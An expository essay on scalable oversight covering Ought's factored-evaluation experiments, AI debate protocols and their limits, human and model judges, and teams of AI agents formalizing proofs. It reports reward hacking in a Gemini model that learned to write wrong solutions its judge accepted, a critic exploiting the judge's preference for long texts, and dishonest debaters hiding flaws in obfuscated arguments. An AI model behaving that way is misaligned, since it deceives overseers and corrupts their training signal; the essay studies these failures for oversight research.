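Ought reported that it hadn't yet shown that the method works reliably. One tree ran for more than two months without producing an answer, although 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments and asked 42 subquestions. The rules make it easy for trees to grow this large. If a judge asks six questions and the six judges below her do the same, the tree has 42 subquestions, and one more level would add 216.

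Ought responded with a version in which the experts agreed to explore a single path through the tree and concede everything else. It also stopped expecting participants to discover good strategies by playing, because they mostly came up with tactics specific to the game's rules and to music reviews. One of the more general ideas was to ask the experts how the judge should choose between them, and then to follow that procedure. Ought thought that none of the strategies was good enough by itself, and that a few people would have to work on them full time. It also decided to give each subtask to several people, so that the malicious expert couldn't win just because one judge misread something.

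### Film reviews, one step at a time

In 2020, Ought tried a simpler design without questions. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, by listing subclaims and short quotes to support each one. Another expert who had read the review added quotes meant to undermine the argument.

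Each judge saw only one step. Some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely the subclaim was. At least four people judged each step, and Ought collected 2,722 judgments in total. Ought accepted a claim only if every step of the argument passed.

The analysis covered 49 claims, of which 24 were true. People who saw only the claim couldn't tell whether it was true, which confirmed that they weren't relying on prior knowledge. The table shows results for claims with no argument, with quotes only (one level), and with subclaims and quotes (two levels). Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that judges accepted.

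| | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone, best setting | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| One level, best setting | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Two levels, best setting | 91% | 42% | 69% |
| Two levels, another setting | 60% | 50% | 59% |

The settings determine how Ought combined the judges' estimates. At the best setting for two levels, a step failed if its lowest estimate was about 23% or less. At the other setting, a step passed only if its 25th-percentile estimate was above 50%. Someone who rejected every claim would have been right 51% of the time.

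At the best setting, the judges accepted only 11 claims, and 10 of them were true. That is encouraging for an overseer who mainly wants to avoid approving false claims. But Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and accepting one more false claim would have reduced precision from 91% to 83%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates.

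The low recall is partly due to the rule that every step must pass. A two-level argument had about four steps, and each was another chance to reject a true claim. The same is true of Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchies, where every reviewer has to approve. Ought hoped to eventually use five-level trees, but these would reject nearly everything unless judgments of single steps became much more reliable.

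Two-level arguments did not clearly do better than one-level arguments, even though the experiment gave the method some advantages. The experts worked for Ought and chose claims that suited a two-level argument. Some participants also judged more than one step of the same argument, though Ought excluded judgments by people who said this had influenced them.

### Evidence that no quote can carry

Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted at one of the settings. One claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes described the group as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", so a judge who saw only these quotes could reasonably think they were teenagers. Hints scattered through the rest of the review suggested that they were older, and one was a college graduate. But the opposing expert could quote only about 200 characters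 from a review that might have 5,000.

Ought described such cases with probabilities. Let S be the claim, q the quote and t the full review. Then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The judge's estimate is reasonable for someone who has seen only the quote, so better judges wouldn't solve the problem. The error resembles the tram official's mistake about the northern depot, but showing the judge any single page wouldn't correct it.

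Missing evidence was harder still to point out. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But he was excited by its artistic treatment of history. None of the subclaims connected his excitement to the politics, and the judges didn't notice. The opposing expert couldn't show them the gap, because a review doesn't state what its author left out.

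Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine cases, and eight also included a step that was too complicated. Ought suggested letting the opposing expert explain an objection instead of only quoting. The expert could then point out a gap, but the judge would have to decide whether to believe the explanation, whereas she could trust that a quote was genuine.

Ought also looked at twelve true claims that the judges had rejected. For half of them, the evidence was too indirect to fit into a small tree. For example, one review implicitly recommends a film in a paragraph about the daily humiliations of its main character, Ruth. The paragraph is positive as a whole, but no single sentence reveals much about the film's quality. In eight of the twelve cases, the experts had made mistakes when they wrote the claims or built the arguments, and these mistakes would be easier to fix.

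### How a debate can settle a large question

Debate is an older proposal that also relies on an opponent. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggest training two AI systems through zero-sum debates, in which a human judge decides which system gave the most useful true information. The judge usually sees the whole debate, unlike the judges of single steps in the film experiment. The debaters follow only one path through the tree of possible arguments, each choosing the point where the other seems weakest.

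The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require, to show how much a judge could learn if that claim is true.

1. Without help, a judge can answer questions that she can work out in a reasonable amount of time. Theorists call this class P, and they count time as reasonable if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.
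2. If one debater may give her an answer with evidence, she can also settle questions whose answers she can check, such as whether a large Sudoku has a solution. This class is NP.
3. If an opponent may reply, she can settle claims such as "this is the cheapest route". She doesn't have to compare all the routes, because the opponent will name a cheaper one if it exists.
4. Further replies extend the range again. If the number of replies can grow with the length of the question, she can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

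In symbols, the debater who speaks first can win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Here q is the question and H is the judge's verdict. The formula means that there is an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further statement x₂, and so on, until the judge says yes.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes, which also works on a small scale. There are six primes between 0 and 15, but suppose a debater, Alice, claims there are seven. Her opponent, Bob, has to prove her wrong.

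1. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. She claims four from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15.
2. Bob disputes the three. Alice splits that range as well, and claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15.
3. Bob disputes the two. Alice claims one prime from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15.
4. Bob disputes the range from 14 to 15. Alice has to name the prime and says 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

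The judge did three additions and checked one number. A million numbers would take only about 20 rounds. If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her two subtotals must be wrong too, so Bob always has something to dispute unless she is telling the truth.

The judge can read even less. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if a debate can settle a yes-or-no question, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed amount to her reading.

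Irving and colleagues also ran a small test with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program given only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, it chose the honest one's answer 88.9% of the time. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't change them, much as Ought's malicious expert could quote selectively but not invent quotes.

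The theorem assumes that the judge gets the last step right and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the primes example, Bob could win only because he always knew which half was wrong.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe this problem in debates between people about physics questions. They call such arguments obfuscated.

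Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. A computer can quickly confirm that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and splits this into two subclaims: it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false, but to say which, she would have to learn something about where the factors are. If she could do this at every step, she would find the factors.

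Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, since the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is hard. The physics arguments worried them more. To defend a wrong answer, a debater looked for a related subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater then argued for this subclaim in the same way, and so on. This produced a long argument with a few false steps, and even the debater didn't know which steps were false.

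Something similar could happen with the tram plan. Suppose an engineer knows from experience that no city could build the line for the stated price. The budget has 1,000 items, each of which looks plausible. If five of them are badly wrong, checking 20 items at random gives her only about a 10% chance of finding one.

The official can't simply believe someone who says the budget has a mistake somewhere, because a liar can say the same about a correct budget. If she checks single items, every item in the correct budget passes, and so does nearly every item in the faulty one. The engineer doubts the budget because of her years of experience with other projects, which she can't easily turn into steps the official can verify. Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something even when they couldn't write a step-by-step argument for it that a layperson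 could check.

Some other tricks were easier to stop. A dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Barnes and Christiano suggested saving a copy of the debater when it makes the statement. The opponent can then question the copy, which has no record of the later debate and so can't adapt its answers to it.

They had no such fix for obfuscated arguments. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could make its conclusion wrong. They saw this as a limit on iterated amplification as well as debate, since both were meant to verify arguments too large for anyone to check in full.

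### Betting on the weak step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can answer directly. Alice gains if she named the right direction and loses if she didn't, in proportion to how far off Bob was. Bob's score is the reverse of hers.

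Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims. Exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the main claim is false and gives every subclaim a 90% chance of being true. These estimates fit together, since nine of the ten are true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, she gains 0.1. If it is false, she loses 0.9. On average she gets

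0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

She can't gain anything by hiding a flaw so well that she can't find it herself. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to pick the false subclaim and would have lost nine times out of ten.

Bob can abuse the new rules too. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 100 steps, all of them necessary. Bob says that her conclusion is false and that each step has a 99% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on each step, so Alice gains almost nothing by correcting him.

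The protocol therefore needs an assumption called stability. Suppose that each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being different from what Alice says. Her argument is ρ-stable if

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

For the argument with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two thirds of the studies do, someone would have to overturn a quarter of those to change the majority, so ρ is 4. A 1% doubt about each study can then add up to at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion.

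Stability also affects how many debates it takes to get a useful training signal. The number grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. With five levels, that is about a thousand debates when ρ is 4 and ten billion when ρ is 100.

If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her conclusion even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer this error to accepting a false conclusion, and they prove that Bob can guard against false conclusions without much more computing power than Alice. How much more he needs depends on how many subclaims she may use. In their bound, each extra subclaim in a split multiplies Bob's work by more than eight, so the method suits only splits with few parts. That limit is hard to reconcile with the drug example, which is stable because it rests on many studies.

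The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but nobody can run the procedure that constructs him because it requires knowing the correct answers. Training would have to find him some other way. The guarantee also applies to average scores over many debates, not to every verdict. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors corrected it in the current version, from July 2026.

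How much this helps an overseer depends on how many important arguments are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect arguments to be stable where many pieces of uncertain evidence support a conclusion, as in much of science and law. Mathematical proofs usually aren't stable, but a computer can check them. The tram plan is a harder case, because one clause on page 40 can reverse a conclusion about the budget and a proof checker can't verify the plan.

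### Human judges

The earliest of these tests with human readers were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, professional writers argued for the right answer and for a wrong one, chose short excerpts in support, and earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story. They were more accurate with the excerpts than with the story alone, but adding the arguments didn't improve their accuracy further.

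Neither writer had replied to the other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added counter-arguments in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also picked the better judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts alone and 72.2% with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference small enough to be chance. Paying them to abstain unless they were quite sure made them more cautious, but the arguments still didn't help.

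In both experiments, the judges could already look at the story and at well-chosen excerpts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes later studies in which debate did help, mostly because the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. The benefit was less consistent when everyone had the same information. So debate works partly by finding the right page for the judge. That would solve the problem with page 40, but it helps less when the overseer can see everything and still doesn't understand it.

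More recent experiments used AI debaters and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and is wrong about half the time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge statements about Covid-19. Half held mainstream views and half were skeptical of the scientific consensus. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with consultancy it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the single adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49% of the people who had started with the right one kept it.

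Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments that few of them knew much about. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. In debate, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued against each other, and in consultancy a single copy gave advice. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no clear difference. The improvement from debate is large, but a judge with 57.6% accuracy in a real oversight problem would still be wrong about two answers in five, which is not much better than tossing a coin.

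Combining judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted judges' votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate didn't improve on the conclusions they had reached from reading it.

These tests may be easier than real oversight in one respect, because the judges knew that one of two answers was wrong, whereas an overseer often deals with a system that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging with an AI system's help, and describes giving such judges useful assistance as a difficult problem in itself.

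### Model judges

In a large tree, most of the judges would have to be models. Carro and colleagues found mixed results when a weaker model served as the judge. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models showed no significant change.

Panels of identical models also tended to conform. In panels of three copies, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up during discussion 26% of the time, while a judge who alone held a wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. The difference between the two kinds of panel was clearer with seven judges than with three.

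In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions under which debate works. A strong model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

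The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the objections instead of summarizing them. A good objection gave the judge something concrete to test, such as an input on which the program fails. Running a program on one input is a self-contained subtask, even if finding that input required understanding the whole program. With only five pairs of models, the pattern is suggestive rather than established. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

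Debate is mainly meant for training, where a model has many chances to discover what its judge gets wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. The model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer.

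The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on how accuracy with the critic then stayed near its peak. An overseer without the correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so she wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long texts. In early runs, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They acknowledge that the limit can keep a critic from explaining a complicated objection. A short critique can identify a wrong line in a calculation, but it may not be enough to explain a flaw that appears only across many pages, like the one Ought's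 experts couldn't show with 200 characters of quotes.

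## What teams of AI agents add to the evidence

Dividing work should be easier for AI agents than it was for the volunteers in Ought's experiments. A designer can give every copy the same good protocol, as Rohin Shah pointed out, and an agent doesn't get tired after its thousandth small task. Researchers have now tested whether teams of agents avoid the losses that human organizations suffer. The teams do remarkably well on some tasks but worse than a single agent on others.

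### Summaries of summaries

In an early experiment, a model did the work of both the readers and the coordinators. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize novels. GPT-3 could read only a few pages at a time, so it summarized short sections, then summarized those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. Human trainers wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, and they could do this quickly without having read the books.

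For about 5% of the books, the summary was as good as one written by a person. The summaries also kept a fair amount of the plot, since another model could use them to answer questions about the books with competitive results.

A tree like this is bound to lose some information, because a model that sees one section can keep only what seems important there. In a detective novel, a glove on a hall table in chapter 2 may identify the murderer in chapter 30, but a model summarizing chapter 2 has no reason to mention it, and later summaries built from that one can't recover it.

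Current models can read an entire novel at once, so they can still look back at the glove when they reach chapter 30. For this task, a longer memory worked better than more workers. But Wu and colleagues' tree had one advantage for an overseer, who could compare any summary with the short text it came from. A model that reads the whole novel and writes a single page leaves no intermediate summaries to check.

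### A million correct moves

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into the smallest steps they could. The player has to move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, single models could reliably solve the puzzle only with five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of its moves will usually fail within a few hundred.

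In Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, each agent makes one move and passes the new position to the next. Several copies propose each move, and MAKER accepts the first proposal that is k votes ahead of every other. If each copy is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right move wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right, and a lead of four gives about 99%. Reaching a lead of four takes only slightly more than four proposals per move, compared with one without voting. MAKER solved the puzzle without error using relatively small models.

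Voting works only if agents propose the right move more often than any wrong one, and copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. MAKER therefore discards any proposal in the wrong format, because an agent that gets the format wrong may also have reasoned badly. Meyerson and colleagues expected this to remove some of the shared mistakes.

The experiment tested only whether agents can carry out a plan. Meyerson and colleagues took the definition of a step as given and said that how to find good ways to split a task is an open question. The puzzle also has a well-known solution that needs no planning. On every other move, the player moves the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction. On the moves in between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A designer who knows this rule can give it to every agent.

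Each agent then needs to know only the current position and the last move. The position is a complete summary of what the earlier agents did, which the relay's players lacked when they opened a ten-page document of notes. MAKER shows that redundancy can overcome unreliable workers when a task has such a summary. Redundancy wouldn't have helped with page 40 of the tram plan, because every copy of the reader would have voted for "none".

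Votes are also easy to count in Towers of Hanoi, because two agents that choose the same move write the same thing. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes a similar combination of small steps and voting for business tasks, where two correct answers may be worded very differently. A person or another model then has to decide whether they mean the same thing.

### Which tasks gain from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team, in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The single agents and the teams all had the same tools, instructions and amount of computation. In "independent" teams, the agents never communicated, and a final step combined their results. In "centralized" teams, a coordinator handed out the work and checked it. In the other two kinds, agents talked directly to one another,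 and one of the two also had a coordinator.

On financial analysis questions, centralized teams scored 80.8% higher than single agents. On web search, teams whose agents talked directly to one another scored 9.2% higher. On a planning task from a game, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. These percentages are relative, so an 80.8% gain would raise a score of 40% to 72%, and a 70% loss would lower it to 12%.

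The pattern fits Simon's account. One agent can look up a company's revenue while another looks up its debts, and neither needs to know how the other does it. In the planning task, each action changes what the next one can achieve, so an agent that has missed a few actions is using outdated information. Kim and colleagues write that a single agent keeps the whole history in one memory, while a team has to compress it into messages and loses detail each time. They cite an earlier finding that the agents in a team agreed on only 34% of the state of their task after ten interactions.

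Coordinators limited the damage from errors. By Kim and colleagues' measure, independent teams amplified individual mistakes 17.2 times, and centralized teams only 4.4 times, because the coordinator caught some mistakes before combining the results. They also used measurable features of the task and team to predict which arrangement would do best, and were right in 87% of the cases they had held back for testing. This suggests that people can tell in advance where decomposition will work, which is encouraging for the view that it depends on the task. Kim and colleagues' predictions of the actual scores were much less accurate.

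They also found that extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent scored above 45%. Later results suggest that this threshold does not hold generally. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested two newer models on building 50 web applications from written specifications. Each model worked both alone and as a lead agent with up to five helpers at a time, at two levels of reasoning effort. Each application's score was the share of tests it passed.

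| Model and reasoning effort | Score alone | Score as a team | Cost per app alone | Cost per app as a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 |

Only the first difference was too large to attribute to chance. Sol therefore gained from a team even though it already scored 77.6% alone. But Kim and colleagues held computation fixed, while Vals AI's teams could use more than single agents, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. Sol scored even higher working alone at maximum effort, though that cost 1.6 times as much as the medium-effort team.

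Most of the extra money went on reading. Every helper had its own copy of the specification and its own record of the work, and had to process both again each time it acted. At maximum effort, Opus's helpers read a median of 224 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per application, compared with 55 million for Opus alone. Steven Byrnes had objected that a hundred engineers must each learn what ten engineers would have learned. Agents duplicate learning in the same way, although they read much faster.

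Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* also reports that teams typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent for an equivalent task. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which also had agents develop applications, token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then began to rise. Copying an agent costs little, but a tree in which the number of agents doubles at every level would still quickly become expensive to run.

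Vals AI noticed that the two lead agents divided the work differently. Sol's lead handed out the parts within minutes and tested the assembled application itself. Opus's lead usually began by writing a contract that described how the parts would fit together, much as Parnas advised programmers to agree on their interfaces. Opus's teams took up to 2.3 times as long as Opus alone, because their helpers worked in successive waves. The comparison can't show whether the contracts were worth the time, since the leads were different models.

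### Agents that agree too soon

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues analyzed seven popular systems for running teams of agents. Across more than 200 tasks, the teams often did barely better than single agents. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of such research, gives one breakdown of the causes of failure. About 42% of failures came from how people had set up the team, such as by giving agents vague roles or no rule for when to stop. About 37% arose between agents, when they passed on incomplete information or made conflicting assumptions. The rest were failures to check the result properly.

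Better instructions alone didn't fix these problems. According to *The Six Sigma Agent*, Cemri and colleagues compared the teams to organizations of capable people that fail because of a flawed structure. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also describes failures that often resemble those of human teams, with each agent deciding on partial information.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed discussions on subjects that included medicine, finance and programming. Mistakes in the first round explained fewer of the failures than what happened after agents began reading one another's answers. Agents settled on an answer too early, ignored an agent that had the right one, or kept a mistaken view of the question. Because the study covers only failures, it can't show how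 often a discussion turns a wrong answer into a right one.

One experiment measures the loss more directly. Suppose four agents must choose between two contractors for the tram line. All four know three advantages of the first contractor. The second has four advantages, but each agent knows only one of them, a different one in each case. Every agent starts with three reasons to choose the first contractor and one to choose the second. They can discover that the second is better only by pooling what they know.

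Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports 400 trials per model in which agents made choices with this structure, such as whom to hire or which property to buy. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. In other trials, four agents discussed the choice and then voted. Claude Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and the other models' groups between 17% and 36%. The other models' groups did worse than the 50% expected from chance because the facts everyone knew pointed to the wrong option.

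This supports John Wentworth in his dispute with Wei Dai. The agents in each group were copies of one model, had the same task and could talk to one another, yet most groups failed to use what their members knew. According to Anthropic, human groups fail in the same way because people discuss what everybody already knows and don't press facts that only they have. The large gap between Mythos 5 and the other models suggests that better models lose less when the facts are split among agents, although groups of Mythos 5 agents still fell well short of one agent with all the facts.

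A coordinator could probably prevent much of this loss by asking each agent to list every fact it has about each contractor, much as the tram official asked her readers to list sums of money. That works when an agent has only a few facts, but one that has read a hundred pages can't list everything and has to guess which facts might matter to someone else.

### How agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem

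In August 2026, dozens of copies of an Anthropic model wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995, is that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2. Mathematicians had expected to spend years rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses.

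The first attempts failed. After some early successes, the agents lost track of what the project had already achieved and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated one another's work, according to Columbia DAPLab (2026). The solution, a platform called Prove2Me, also came from Columbia. It keeps a shared map of every statement, the smaller statements it depends on, and which of them still need a proof.

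A much easier theorem shows how the agents could divide the work. Suppose they have to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. One agent splits this goal into three statements.

1. n³ − n is divisible by 2.
2. n³ − n is divisible by 3.
3. Any number that is divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6.

One agent proves the goal from three formal statements without knowing how the other agents will prove them. Three other agents each prove one statement without needing to know the goal. A formal statement is a complete interface because it has only one meaning and contains everything one agent needs to know about another's work. The message "the depot has funding" sounds just as definite, but it doesn't specify which depot.

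Each agent can use Lean to check that its proof is correct, just as someone opening Simon's defective safe can tell from a click that a dial is set correctly. Later changes to other pieces can't undo that result.

Lean also checks the split. If the first agent left out the second statement, Lean would reject its proof of the goal, since an even number isn't always divisible by 6. The tram official had no such check on the two questions she started with.

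Splitting the work still went wrong when an agent wrote a false statement. Lean would never accept a proof of it, so the error could not get into the finished proof, but agents could waste days trying to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, explains that other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about.

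Even here, checking every piece separately was not quite enough. Prove2Me compared each proof only with the statements directly below it in the map. In principle, one agent could have proved statement A from statement B while another proved B from A, and both proofs would have passed. The agents therefore planned to search for such circles in the final check. The team also recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and built them as a single project. A computer can run these checks on a proof of any length, but an overseer with a hundred reports on a plan has no comparable way to find out whether two of them depend only on each other.

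Because the agents worked separately, they duplicated much of their work. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Christiano and colleagues had been willing to accept this kind of waste, and it did little harm to a proof that only had to be correct.

### Where people stepped in

During the eleven days, people wrote only one line of Lean, which states the theorem, and occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged the agents. Anthropic gives the example of a researcher who asked the agents to finish the part about Mazur's theorem soon.

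But mathematicians had already found the most important divisions. The agents followed a published account of Wiles's argument, which shows that any counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would produce a particular curve. One part proves that such a curve must be related to a certain type of function, and another proves that no suitable function exists. Mathematicians took decades to discover that the problem could be divided this way. The agents still had to find thousands of smaller divisions, which is impressive.

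Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has a five-year grant to do the same work by hand. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalization can now do. AI has also recently produced new mathematics, in work on the Riemann hypothesis, but a system's ability to find a proof does not establish that a team could find it in small pieces.

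Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second attempt in which 1,000 agents proved the theorem in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. They used a third as many tokens as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long. One agent led the other 999, splitting up the work and assigning it, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes.

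The lead agent could supervise 999 subordinates, more than anyone in a ministry could, because an automatic grader checked each proof and the lead didn't have to read it. With such a check, a subordinate's report can't be wrong, so control loss matters much less.

The second team also began with more help. It had a one-sentence sketch of the argument, a list of the final theorem and 59 milestones, the definitions used in them, and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. The experiment shows that a very large team can fill in an existing plan without human direction, but it does not show whether the team could have written the plan.

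People were more involved in formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetries, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof that the list of them is complete runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the blueprint they gave the agents at the start. According to Huxiu's Chinese news report *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the project divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

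The original proof was one of the largest divisions of intellectual work ever attempted. About 100 mathematicians worked on it for decades, and according to Huxiu, no one had ever read all of it. They announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one part was missing until 2004, when two mathematicians filled the gap with 1,221 pages.

Translating it into Lean exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments. The most serious was a step in a 1986 proof that a counterexample showed to be false. Experts on the original proof helped Axiom's team find another route, which required a new theorem. The human division of labor had therefore reached the right conclusion, which counts against the most pessimistic view, but the false step had been in print for forty years. Lean checks the proof of each result, whereas the mathematicians who used the 1986 result needed only its statement and could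 easily assume that someone else had checked the proof.

### Without a proof checker

Agents have a harder time when they get no signal that a piece of their work is right. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game for people to play in a web browser. Anthropic describes the results as consistently bad. The games ran at speeds people couldn't follow, and their interfaces were incomprehensible. Giving the agents set roles or appointing one as chief executive made little difference.

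The teams had different coordination problems. Agents running older models made conflicting changes to the same files, then abandoned many of them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview largely avoided conflicts because each agent stayed within its own files. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents both worked on one another's files and combined most of their changes, but its games were poor too. A test can show that a piece of the program runs, but the agents lacked the taste to tell whether it made the game more enjoyable.

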